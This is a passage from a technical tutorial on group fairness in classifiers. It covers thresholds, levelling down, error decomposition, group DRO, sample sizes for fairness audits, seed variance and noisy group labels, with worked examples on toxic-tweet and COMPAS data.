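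Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, make this choice by solving a linear program. They start from the TPR and FPR that each group's thresholds can achieve, including random mixtures of two thresholds. Accuracy is a linear function of these two rates, so a computer can quickly and exactly find the most accurate combination that keeps differences between groups within a tolerance. The mixtures matter most for coarse scores such as the ten levels of COMPAS. If one cut-off gives 63% accuracy and the next gives 67%, applying the second to a random three quarters of the group and the first to the rest gives 66% on average. The method can also enforce several criteria at once. On COMPAS and census data, they report approximate demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.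 They caution that thresholds estimated from small samples are sensitive to noise.

Many classifiers do not start with the best threshold for each group, so changing a threshold can raise accuracy for the worse-served group. The tweet classifier is an extreme example, because flagging every tweet in African American English would probably be more accurate than its actual decisions. Lowering the threshold for that dialect could therefore raise its accuracy to match Standard American English without changing any decisions on Standard American English tweets. It would also remove more harmless posts by the group that already has more wrongful removals, and the accuracy difference would not show this.

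Group weights have a similar limit if a classifier receives group membership as an input and is flexible enough to treat each group separately. Multiplying a group's errors by 0.6 or 1.4 doesn't change which decisions minimise them. In theory, the weights have no effect until the better-served group's weight falls to zero, when its errors no longer count. Weights can raise the other group's accuracy only where the groups need different values of shared parameters or where limited data leave room for better learning.

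### Thresholds against training-time methods

For equalized odds, the evidence favours thresholds. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), André Cruz and Moritz Hardt used thousands of models on tabular datasets to compare adjusting a trained classifier's decisions by group with methods applied before or during training. At every level of fairness, the adjusted classifiers were at least as accurate as any alternative they could feasibly evaluate. They attributed earlier contrary findings to two mistakes: comparing methods built on different underlying models, and comparing classifiers that met the constraint to different degrees. The GAP experiments on toxic speech have the second problem.

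These results don't necessarily hold for text and images, or for accuracy parity. Adjusting a fixed classifier is also not always optimal. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) cite a 2017 proof of this for equalized odds and describe thresholding as often less accurate than training-time methods.

Their own approach combines the two, for demographic parity. One number t sets both thresholds. With p₁ and p₀ as the group shares, the best thresholds on the true probability are

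½ + t / (2p₁) for group 1 and ½ − t / (2p₀) for group 0

With shares of 0.36 and 0.64 and t = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.64 and 0.42. A quick search finds the smallest t that meets the tolerance, so changing the tolerance later requires no retraining.

They then ask how much accuracy a looser tolerance recovers. Returning a case to its more likely label raises the expected number of correct decisions by |2q − 1|, where q is the probability that the case is positive. For q = 0.7, the gain is 0.4. They use a theorem based on the sum of these gains to train the network to place cases near the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, where a small relaxation returns many of them to their more likely labels. On real datasets, their method consistently beat plain thresholding and was competitive with training-time methods. The scores that are best for one threshold may therefore not be the best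 to adjust later. Their formula has no counterpart for accuracy parity, where shifting away from a best threshold only lowers a group's accuracy.

### Is the group known at prediction time?

Separate thresholds require the system to know each person's group when it makes the decision, but often nobody has recorded the group or rules forbid using it. Reweighting, constraints and reductions need group membership only during training, an advantage that Agarwal and colleagues stress. For large networks, FairGrad or a multiplier updated from the count is more practical, because each trains only one classifier. Reductions suit smaller models that take little compute to train many times.

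A classifier that is not given group labels may still infer the group. Dialect is visible in a tweet's wording, so the network can treat the two groups differently.

If group membership is available, a developer should first plot each group's accuracy against the threshold on held-out data. If the group with lower accuracy is not at its peak, moving its threshold is the simplest correction, though the developer should check which errors increase. If both groups are at their peaks, changing thresholds can narrow the gap only by reducing accuracy for the group with higher accuracy. Raising the other group's accuracy then requires different training, better features or more data.

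In the tweet data, software predicts each tweet's dialect. A system could use these predictions to apply a separate threshold to each dialect, but whenever a prediction was wrong, the tweet would get the other group's threshold.

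## When the difference closes because one group does worse

Once each group has the threshold that maximizes its accuracy, moving a threshold can narrow the accuracy difference only by lowering the better-served group's accuracy. Closing a gap this way is usually called levelling down. A training penalty can also cause it, but less visibly, because the penalty shrinks whether one group improves or the other gets worse. Whether a developer can avoid levelling down depends on why the groups' accuracies differ.

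### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

error of group g = N_g + B_g + V_g

- N is noise, the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. If 20% of tweets with a certain wording are harmless, the best rule still gets one in five of them wrong.
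- B is bias in the statistical sense, the error of a model too simple for the group, such as a straight boundary where the group needs a curved one.
- V is variance, the error that comes from having too little data, so that another training sample would have given different predictions.

The gap between two groups is the sum of the three differences:

error gap = |(N₁ − N₀) + (B₁ − B₀) + (V₁ − V₀)|

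When the loss is a count of errors, the terms of the decomposition are multiplied by extra factors. Take cases with an 80% chance of being positive, and suppose 90% of possible training samples produce a classifier that calls them positive. The error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. Bias is zero and variance is 10 points, so noise accounts for only 16 points rather than 20, because some of the minority predictions are correct. The noise term therefore depends slightly on the model, so the paper's claim that noise cancels when comparing two models on the same data is only approximately true for error counts.

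More cases from the same population reduce variance but not noise or bias. A more flexible model can reduce bias, and new features can reduce noise. Training a separate model for each group also reduces bias, but each model learns from fewer cases. Chen, Johansson and Sontag found in preliminary tests that separate classifiers raised the error of both groups. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) trained separate models for men and women on credit records of 1,000 people. The separate models were 65.9% accurate, compared with 70.7% for a single model.

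To find out which cause is at work, a developer can train on growing subsets of the data, measure each group's error on held-out cases, and fit the curve

error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of cases n grows. The curve flattens at a level δ that contains the noise and the bias, so more data cannot remove a gap between the groups' values of δ. If a more flexible model lowers δ, part of δ was bias. Retraining on resampled data gives a direct estimate of variance. Noise is the hardest of the three to estimate, and δ is uncertain when the curve is still falling steeply.

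Chen, Johansson and Sontag measured how differences in error between men and women changed with training set size for income prediction on the Adult data. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, the difference in false negative rates fell by 40%. From their curves, they estimated that it would be about 4 points with unlimited data, compared with 6 points for their classifier. The difference in false positive rates was already about 8 points, and they estimated that it would be 8 with unlimited data, so more of the same data would not reduce it. Their nearest-neighbour estimates of noise were 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women.

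They also looked for parts of the data where new features might help. Among executives and managers, the classifier missed 41% of the women who earned over $50,000 and 16% of the men. In other occupations it missed 54% of the women who earned that much and 46% of the men. The gap is larger among executives and managers, so finer categories of managerial job might reduce it.

Group size and base rate don't reliably indicate the cause. When the same researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, White patients made up 71% of the data but did not get the most accurate predictions. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), but the error rates of their predictions were very different.

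For the toxic tweets, noise cannot be the main cause. Flagging every tweet in African American English would be wrong about 4% of the time, so noise accounts for at most about 4 points of the error. The unpenalised classifier was wrong on 15.5% of these tweets, so at least 11 points must come from bias, variance or a training loss that does not target plain accuracy.

### What a large penalty rewards

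Suppose that two groups have error rates of 7% and 16%, and use these as the losses in the GAP formula. The total is 0.07 + 0.16 + λ × 0.09² = 0.23 + 0.0081λ. A classifier that is wrong 22% of the time in both groups has no penalty and a total of 0.44. Its total is lower once

λ > (0.44 − 0.23) / 0.0081 = 25.9

although both groups are worse off. If the overall loss is the average of two equally large groups instead of their sum, the crossing point is 13.0.

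Training would not settle on errors of 22% and 22% if it could reach 16% and 16%, which total 0.32. If the better-served group's error can rise on its own, raising it lowers the loss once λ exceeds 5.6, when that group's gradient weight turns negative. At λ = 26, its error would settle at about 14%, and the other group's would not improve.

Both groups can do worse when they share parameters. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the harder group's loss is 0.6 + 0.2(θ − 1)², and the easier group's loss is 0.1 + 0.2θ².

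| Penalty weight λ | θ | Harder group's loss | Easier group's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Up to λ = 1.67, the penalty lowers the harder group's loss and raises the easier group's. Beyond that, θ moves past the harder group's best value and both losses rise. At λ = 10, the harder group's loss is back to its starting value, while the easier group's has more than tripled. The difference in the last column shrinks throughout, so a developer who watched only that column would miss the rise in both losses.

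### Evidence from trained classifiers

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. They compared oversampling, adversarial training, fairness penalties and several other published methods, each with its own unconstrained baseline, and averaged the results over 13 labels. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both groups, usually more for the better-served group. This narrowed the difference in true positive rates, so the classifiers were fairer by the usual measure.

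Their explanation starts from the decomposition. A large image network can fit its whole training set, and most image datasets record a single label per picture, so measured noise and bias are both near zero. What remains is

error gap ≈ |V₁ − V₀|

and that gap appears only on new cases. A constraint on training errors is already satisfied and cannot tell the network how to generalise better. Anything that makes the network worse overall, such as extra noise in the gradients, can still shrink the gap.

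Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned each method separately on seven image datasets. They also tuned the plain baseline, which many earlier comparisons had not done. For each method, they used validation data to choose a model that helped both groups, if there was one, and then checked it on test data. The table counts datasets by what happened to each group on the test data.

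| Method | Both groups gain | Only the worse-served gains | Both lose | Only the better-served gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GapReg, a penalty on group disparities | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Group DRO (explained below) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| FSCL, which pulls together cases of the same class from different groups | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| RandAugment, which randomly alters training images | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GapReg, which is a different method from the GAP loss, cut the accuracy gap on CelebA from 6.8 points to 5.9, but accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2% for the worse-served group and from about 90.5% to 89.1% for the other. The selection rule favoured models that helped both groups, so five losses in seven is a poor result.

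RandAugment does not target fairness, but it was the only method in the benchmark that helped both groups on every dataset. Tan and colleagues say it improves both fairness and accuracy, but by their own measure of accuracy parity, the gap widened on five of the seven datasets because the group with higher accuracy gained more. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the developer wants parity.

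Small models on tabular data behave differently. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight mitigation methods on 32 tasks, each with one protected attribute. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the privileged group's true positive rate fell significantly in 50.8%, while the unprivileged group's rose in 55.5% and fell in 4.3%. They call this a zero-sum trade-off. When they applied the strongest method to the unprivileged group alone, that group gained and the privileged group's rates stayed the same.

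However, these rates measure favourable decisions and are a poor guide to accuracy. The unprivileged group's false positive rate also rose in 60.9% of combinations. On average across tasks, one reweighting method raised that group's true positive rate by 5.5 points and its false positive rate by 3.8. With exactly those changes, accuracy for a group rises only if its base rate is above about 41%.

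The GAP loss falls between the two patterns. In the seven-group experiment on target-group detection, Gupta and colleagues report that balanced accuracy rose from 65.0% to 79.0% for posts about Native Americans and fell from 86.9% to 83.9% for posts about Black people. The average over groups rose by almost five points. On HateXplain, a second dataset with five groups, the gap narrowed because the highest group fell from 81.8% to 77.5% and the lowest rose from 70.8% to 72.3%, while the average did not change. Gupta and colleagues froze the language layers and trained only the small layers on top, so the network probably could not fit every training post, which would leave some errors for the penalty to act on.

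Levelling down also happens with measures other than accuracy. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees ads for opportunities. It found that the system reduced the disparities measured under the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

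### Is it ever right to level down?

The case against closing a gap by making one group worse off is easiest to see in medicine. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, accepting more false alarms, until catching more cases would reduce accuracy too much. The only way left to close the remaining gap is to tell some high-risk white patients that they are at low risk. This helps no Black patients and leaves some white patients' cancers untreated.

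Mittelstadt and colleagues add that this shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, can stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and misses a chance to fix the causes, such as poor data or poor access to care. Their objection applies only to losses that do not help the worse-off group, so it would not cover lowering one group's recall to free up scans for another.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the general form of the objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding the sighted would make the world better in at least one respect, which many people find absurd.

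Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin accept that levelling down is better in one respect and deny that this is absurd. Equality is one value among several, so levelling down can still be much worse overall. Someone who holds this view can prefer error rates of 7% and 16% to 22% for both groups, but must count the nine-point gap as a real drawback, which might decide a closer case. Suppose a court has a translation tool that works well for Spanish speakers and badly for Somali speakers. Refusing to use it for anyone helps no Somali speaker, yet the court might reasonably think it owes every defendant the same quality of hearing.

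Another defence is that closing the gap can have later benefits. People whom a system serves badly may stop using it, so the next version has less data about them and serves them worse. Where people compete for a fixed number of jobs, a system that recognises qualified men more reliably than qualified women gives men places that women would have had. If everybody gets the same bad service, influential people also have a reason to demand a better one.

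These are serious arguments, but anyone making them has to show that the better-served group's accuracy harms the other group, now or later, and a developer can check whether it does. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that the field does not do the measurement needed to justify levelling down, and that it can rarely be justified in practice. That seems right for cancer screening and toxic speech, where a correct decision about one person's scan or post takes nothing from anybody else. It is less obvious for hiring. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group and raising the groups that fall short.

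### Training for the worst-off group

Minimax fairness drops the difference from the objective and asks for the best possible result for whichever group does worst:

minimise, over classifiers, the largest group error

Training replaces the errors with cross-entropy losses. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps a weight w_g for each group and repeats two updates:

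1. Multiply each w_g by e^(η × L_g), where L_g is the group's current loss and η a small step size, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ w_g L_g.

With losses of 0.3 and 0.5, equal starting weights and η = 0.1, the weights become 0.495 and 0.505 after one step. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88.

Each step in minimizing the largest group loss is ordinary weighted training, because the largest loss equals the largest weighted average of the group losses. The weights are never negative, so no step is meant to raise any group's loss. Cross-entropy is still a surrogate for accuracy, but a group's loss limits its error rate, so a worst-group loss of 0.1 keeps every group's error below 15%.

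In the toy model with the table above, minimax training stops at θ = 1, where the harder group's loss reaches its minimum of 0.60. The other group's loss is 0.30, so a difference of 0.30 remains. Requiring equality would raise both losses to 0.71. In the earlier toy model for the GAP loss, the two objectives agree because the groups' losses meet at 0.66 before the harder group's loss reaches its minimum.

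Under the minimax objective, the better group's weight keeps shrinking while the other group stays behind. The objective then doesn't reward improving the better group, or penalize making it worse as long as its loss stays below the worst group's. A developer can limit this by setting a minimum weight for each group.

Like FairGrad, group DRO loses its signal in a network that fits its training set, in its case because all the group losses approach zero. This is consistent with its poor results in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, where both groups did worse than under the tuned baseline on five of the seven datasets.

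Zietlow and colleagues instead chose the worst group by its error on held-out images and generated new training images for it by blending existing ones. When they defined groups by gender alone and used 10,000 training images, the worse group's accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the difference in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. They then formed four groups from gender and the true label, and trained on 160,000 images. The worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. When they generated images without targeting the worst group, its accuracy was 61.8%, so the gain came from the targeting. They reported each model at the point in training where its worst group did best, which inflates all the figures somewhat.

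They advise practitioners to collect real data for the worst group, check again on held-out cases, and repeat. This works only if variance is the cause. If the group's learning curve has already flattened, the remaining options are new features or a better model.

### How to detect levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues note that standard fairness reports reduce two groups' results to one gap, which hides any fall in a group's accuracy. To detect levelling down, the developer needs each group's accuracy under the penalised classifier and under the same classifier trained without the penalty. Tan and colleagues require that no group's error exceed its error under the unpenalised model.

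On the tweets, the GAP loss fails this test because it lowered accuracy for Standard American English by three points. A developer should ask whether the gain on African American English required that drop. Training with a smaller λ, or moving only the threshold for African American English, would help answer that.

A badly tuned unpenalised baseline makes almost any method look harmless, so the baseline should get the same search over learning rates and optimisers as the penalised classifier. Tan and colleagues pick the baseline candidate closest to an ideal point, where each group's accuracy is the highest that any candidate achieved for that group.

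The comparison must also use cases that were not used to choose the model. One method in the benchmark, DFR, helped both groups on all seven datasets when measured on the validation data used to choose the models, but on only two when measured on the test data.

Random variation between training runs can also look like levelling down. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measured how often an audit would show better fairness while the model got worse. The rate was 69.9% across all the mitigation methods, compared with 55.0% for pairs of ordinary training runs that differed only in their random seed. Threshold adjustment accounted for almost all of the difference between these rates. A developer should therefore train the unpenalised model from several seeds, and treat a group's loss of accuracy as real only if it is larger than the usual variation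 between those runs.

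## Testing whether the trained classifier has equal accuracy

A developer chooses penalty weights, thresholds and often the random seed by looking at measured accuracy, so the final test needs cases that played no part in those choices. The test itself is counting:

1. Before training, set aside a test set, separate from the validation data used for tuning.
2. Write down the groups, the threshold and the largest accuracy difference that would be acceptable.
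3. Apply the threshold to the test cases and count. For each group, record the number of positives and negatives, the accuracy, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Soft accuracy and the value of the penalty play no part here.
4. Count the same things for a model trained without the penalty, on the same test cases.
5. Train both models again from several random seeds and repeat the count.
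6. Calculate a margin of error for every difference.

The counts of positives and negatives show which rates are reliable. Gupta and colleagues' test set probably includes only about 30 harmless tweets in African American English. If a classifier wrongly flags 4 of those 30, its false positive rate is 13%, with a 95% margin of error of 12 percentage points.

Step 4 can reveal levelling down, and the comparison is more precise when both models are tested on the same cases. Suppose the penalty corrects 40 errors among a group's 1,000 cases and introduces 10 new ones, which raises accuracy from 87% to 90%. The margin of error on that 3-point gain is 1.4 points, but it would be 2.8 points if each model were tested on a separate sample of 1,000.

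### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a classifier is right on 84% of 100 cases from one group and 90% of 1,000 cases from another. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 100 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) = 0.038

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7.4 points, on either side of the 6-point difference, so it runs from −1.4 to 13.4. The developer can't rule out that the groups are equally accurate, or that the gap is 13 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With 10,000 cases from the larger group instead of 1,000, the margin would still be 7.2 points.

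This formula relies on a normal approximation that is poor for small counts. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses it only when each group has at least 30 cases of each outcome. Otherwise, the paper starts from a neutral prior, updates it with the counts, and draws many pairs of rates from the resulting distribution. The paper tests rates of positive predictions, but the method also works for accuracy. The smaller group above has only 16 errors, so the second method applies and gives an interval from roughly −0.3 to 14.6 points. The conclusion is the same, although the interval barely includes zero.

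For planning, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the total number of cases needed as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² / p + σ₂² / (1 − p)) / (d − tolerance)²

Here d is the true difference in accuracy, p is the share of test cases from group 1, and each group's σ² is its accuracy times its error rate. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table applies the formula with the tolerance set to zero and the better-served group's accuracy set to 90%.

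| True difference | Cases per group, equal groups | Smaller group, if the other is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 490 | 310 |
| 3 points | 1,770 | 1,060 |
| 2 points | 3,840 | 2,250 |
| 1 point | 14,750 | 8,390 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. At 6 points, the last column means 3,400 cases in total instead of 980, although it looks cheaper, so a developer who pays for each label should oversample the small group. The best split samples each group in proportion to its σ, which here means taking 55% of the cases from the less accurate group. Testing against a tolerance also takes more cases. Showing that a true difference of 6 points exceeds a tolerance of 2 takes 2.25 times as many cases as showing that it exceeds zero.

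Failing to find a difference in accuracy is weak evidence of equality, because a small test set can easily miss a real difference. Singh and colleagues note that internal auditors may prefer to swap the hypotheses, so that the developer has to demonstrate fairness. One way is to require the whole confidence interval for the accuracy difference to lie within the tolerance. For two groups with 87% accuracy and a tolerance of 2 points, this requires about 2,170 cases per group even if the measured difference is zero.

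The standard error formula also gives intervals for the toxic-speech results. With about 900 and 1,580 test tweets in the two groups, the interval is about 3.1 to 8.7 points for the unpenalised difference of 5.9 points, and about −2.6 to 2.8 points for the GAP loss's difference of 0.09. The unpenalised classifier was clearly unequal, and the one trained with the GAP loss may still be off by two points.

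### Many overlapping groups

Two dialects, two sexes and five age bands make 20 groups. If a test set of 2,480 cases were spread evenly over them, each group would have 124 cases, and the margin of error for the accuracy gap between one group and everyone else would be about 5.4 points at 90% accuracy. If the classifier were equally accurate on all 20 groups and the tests were independent, testing each group at the 5% level would give about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 20 (the Bonferroni correction) lowers that chance to at most 5% but widens the margin to about 8.4 points.

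A test can miss a large accuracy gap when a group is very small. If everyone else has a 10% error rate, a group of ten needs at least four errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the test would not flag an accuracy of 70% in that group.

The usual summary of accuracy differences is the gap between the best and worst group, which sampling noise tends to inflate. If ten groups each have 100 cases and a true accuracy of exactly 90%, the measured gap will typically be about 9 points. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summaries of this kind overstate disparities on average. For the variance between groups, subtracting the average sampling variance removes most of the excess.

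Overlapping groups complicate the correction, because a woman over 60 counts in "women", in "over 60" and in "women over 60". The Bonferroni correction remains valid but is stricter than necessary. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes an audit that needs only held-out data and bounds the disparities of many groups at once. According to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), the audit uses a bootstrap, which resamples the test cases many times to see how much the results vary.

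*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) replaces the largest gap with a relaxed measure based on the tail of the worst gaps. The number of cases needed no longer depends on the number of groups, but it grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the gap to detect. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε⁴ is 160,000 before constants, so the method makes sense only with very many groups and a lot of data.

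Small groups also cause problems in training, because a penalty on many sparse groups pushes the classifier to remove gaps that are only noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this fairness overfitting. Its training method mainly penalises the part of a gap that exceeds roughly what sampling could explain. Its test measure, the significant excess, is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The excess is zero for the gap of 6 ± 7.4 points and 3.1 for the unpenalised tweet classifier. An excess of zero can mean only that the group is tiny, so it should appear next to the group's size.

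### Equal in training, unequal in testing

Comparing three numbers, the penalty's value, the accuracy difference on training data and the difference on test data, usually identifies what went wrong.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy near 100% in every group, test difference unchanged | The network memorised the training cases, so the penalty had nothing to act on |
| Penalty and training difference fall, test difference does not | The penalty fitted accidents of the training sample |
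| Penalty falls, training difference does not | Surrogate error |
| Test difference varies widely between seeds | Unstable training |

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out the first two patterns in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained a network to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays and compared its AUC for men and women. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

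| Penalty | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in group losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Rates of positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The training gap was close to zero without a penalty, so the penalties had almost nothing to correct. The researchers conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new cases than ordinary training does. The test results are weak evidence for this because the test set had only 234 images. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the gaps were small with or without a penalty.

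The face-recognition results are stronger evidence. Changing the training loss to separate women's faces more sharply reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training set. On photographs of 1,000 other people, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1, because accuracy for women fell by 5 points. A test set should therefore contain new people as well as new pictures, and a test set of tweets should likewise contain new authors.

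Applying the penalty to held-out data didn't help. The chest X-ray gaps on the test set were all larger than without a penalty, and the researchers suggest that the network overfitted the held-out cases as well. The penalty's gradient flows through every held-out case, so the network can fit each of them, unlike when held-out data is used only to count errors and set one weight per group. The researchers also saw surrogate error, with the penalties leaving slightly larger AUC gaps even on the cases they were applied to.

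The penalty on group losses, which is closely related to the GAP loss, narrowed the test gap between men and women. But it widened the gaps between age groups for consolidation, the condition where it had helped most. A developer should therefore also test for gaps across attributes that the penalty left out.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found this overfitting in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which compared ordinary training with three fairness penalties on the COMPAS data, using sex as the attribute. Every method was less fair on new defendants than on the training set, especially with little data, and some penalties doubled this shortfall. They prove an upper bound on the shortfall when fairness is measured by the difference in average predictions, and the bound depends on the group sizes through 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2). With groups of 100 and 1,000 cases, the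 smaller group contributes about nine tenths of that sum, which matches the test-set arithmetic.

Retraining only the last layer seems to help. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) first trained a network normally to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs. They then froze everything but the last layer and retrained that layer with a fairness penalty on a small sample balanced by class and sex. Compared with penalising the whole network, this improved all their fairness measures and narrowed the gap between training and test results, though the penalties still lowered accuracy somewhat. Gupta and colleagues also trained only the last layer, which may partly explain why their penalty still worked on test tweets.

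### Differences between training runs

Changing the random seed used in training can change a classifier's fairness while barely changing its overall accuracy. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) trained toxic-text classifiers from several random seeds. For one large language model, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while the departure from equalized odds ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of the variation in fairness between training runs to the order in which the network sees the training cases. They trained 50 small networks on census data to predict income. The fairness measure barely changed between runs when only the starting weights varied, but when only the order varied, it changed as much as when both did. The most recent batches have a disproportionate effect on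 small groups, where the network's predictions are least stable. The variation persisted under three bias-mitigation methods. It also appears between epochs of a single run, so a developer who can't train many networks can estimate it from the spread over late epochs. This estimate would be useful for COMPAS, where GAP's results are volatile.

A larger test set does not remove the variation between training seeds. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model from six seeds. The error rate for Black speakers differed by 4.68 points between the best and worst runs, while the usual 95% interval, from resampling one run's test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. They report the ratio of these ranges, 2.7, but the ratio of standard deviations is about four, because six runs typically span 2.5 standard deviations and a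 95% interval spans 3.9. On a separate accent test, nearly quadrupling the number of recordings cut the sampling interval ninefold but left the spread between seeds almost unchanged. More than doubling the training data, however, reduced the effect of the seed.

Whether a developer needs to train with several seeds depends on the claim. To claim that a particular classifier is equally accurate across groups, the developer only needs to account for sampling error on fresh test cases, because only that one set of weights will be deployed. Several seeds are needed to claim that a loss produces equally accurate classifiers. Choosing the seed with the smallest accuracy difference on the test set and then reporting that difference supports neither claim, so the developer should choose the seed on validation data.

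A group's estimated accuracy can be imprecise even when every seed gives the same result. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of adjustments to a vendor's early warning system, reran its bias-mitigation method with 20 seeds and got identical results by gender every time. One of the gender groups had only 42 members, so its true positive rate of 0.667 is still very uncertain. The paper's results table is a useful model, with true and false positive rates and the size of every group.

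### Wrong groups and wrong labels

Counting correct predictions by group assumes that the groups and the labels are right, but in the tweet data the groups are software's guesses. Suppose a share a of the tweets in the "African American English" pile really come from African American authors, as does a share b of the tweets in the other pile. If accuracy depends only on who the author is, then

measured difference = (a − b) × true difference

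With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, a true difference of 8.4 points is measured as 5.9. Noise of this kind shrinks the measured gap but cannot reduce it to zero, so closing the measured gap would also close the real one.

Dialect software breaks that assumption, because its output and the toxicity classifier's both depend on the tweet's wording. In an invented example, 1,000 Black and 1,000 White authors write one tweet each. The software labels 600 of the Black authors' tweets African American English and all the other tweets Standard. The classifier is right on 88% of those 600, on 83% of the Black authors' other 400, and on 90% of the White authors' tweets. Its accuracy is then 88% for both dialect labels, so the measured difference is zero, even though its accuracy is 86% for Black authors and 90% for White authors.

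*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives the error in measured disparities when an auditor has only a probability that each person belongs to a group. It offers a bound for some measures and a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the disparity under different assumptions about how accurate the probabilities are. These probabilities may be much less accurate for the smallest groups. The best remedy is even a small sample of people who state their own group, because it shows how often the software that estimates the probabilities is wrong and whether it makes mistakes on the same people as the classifier.

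Biased labels are harder to handle. If a share e of a group's labels is wrong, the classifier's real accuracy can be up to e above or below its measured accuracy. Annotators marked 96% of the tweets in African American English as toxic. If only 85% were toxic and the other 11% were harmless tweets marked by mistake, a measured accuracy of 87.3% could correspond to a real accuracy anywhere from 76% to 98%. A classifier that flagged every tweet would have a measured accuracy of 96% but a real accuracy of 85%. Equal accuracy on such labels only means that the classifier agrees with the annotators equally often in each group, including where their labels are prejudiced.

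Software can look for suspicious labels, but it has the same weakness. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, train a model on part of the data, predict the rest, and count how often confident predictions contradict the labels in each group. They caution that without independently checked labels, the counts are only proxies and may reflect the model's own systematic errors. For the tweets, a model trained on the same labels would probably learn the annotators' bias and flag few of the biased labels. Asking people who speak the dialect to relabel 300 random tweets would be more informative. If they found 10% of the labels wrong, the margin of error would be 3.4 percentage points.

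### What to report

An honest report of such a classifier can fit on one page. It should contain:

- the threshold, the tolerance, and when the developer fixed them
- for each group, the numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy, and true and false positive rates
- the accuracy difference with its interval, and the smallest difference the test could have detected
- the same figures for the unpenalised model
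- the number of seeds, the spread between them, and how the developer chose the final model
- who assigned the groups and the labels, and any check on either
- results for attributes that the penalty did not cover

For the GAP tweet classifier, the main finding would be 87.3% accuracy on roughly 900 tweets from one dialect group and 87.4% on roughly 1,580 from the other. The difference is 0.1 points, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, compared with a difference of 5.9 points without the penalty. The caveats would be that software guessed the dialects, the labels may be biased, and one of the false positive rates depends on about 30 tweets.

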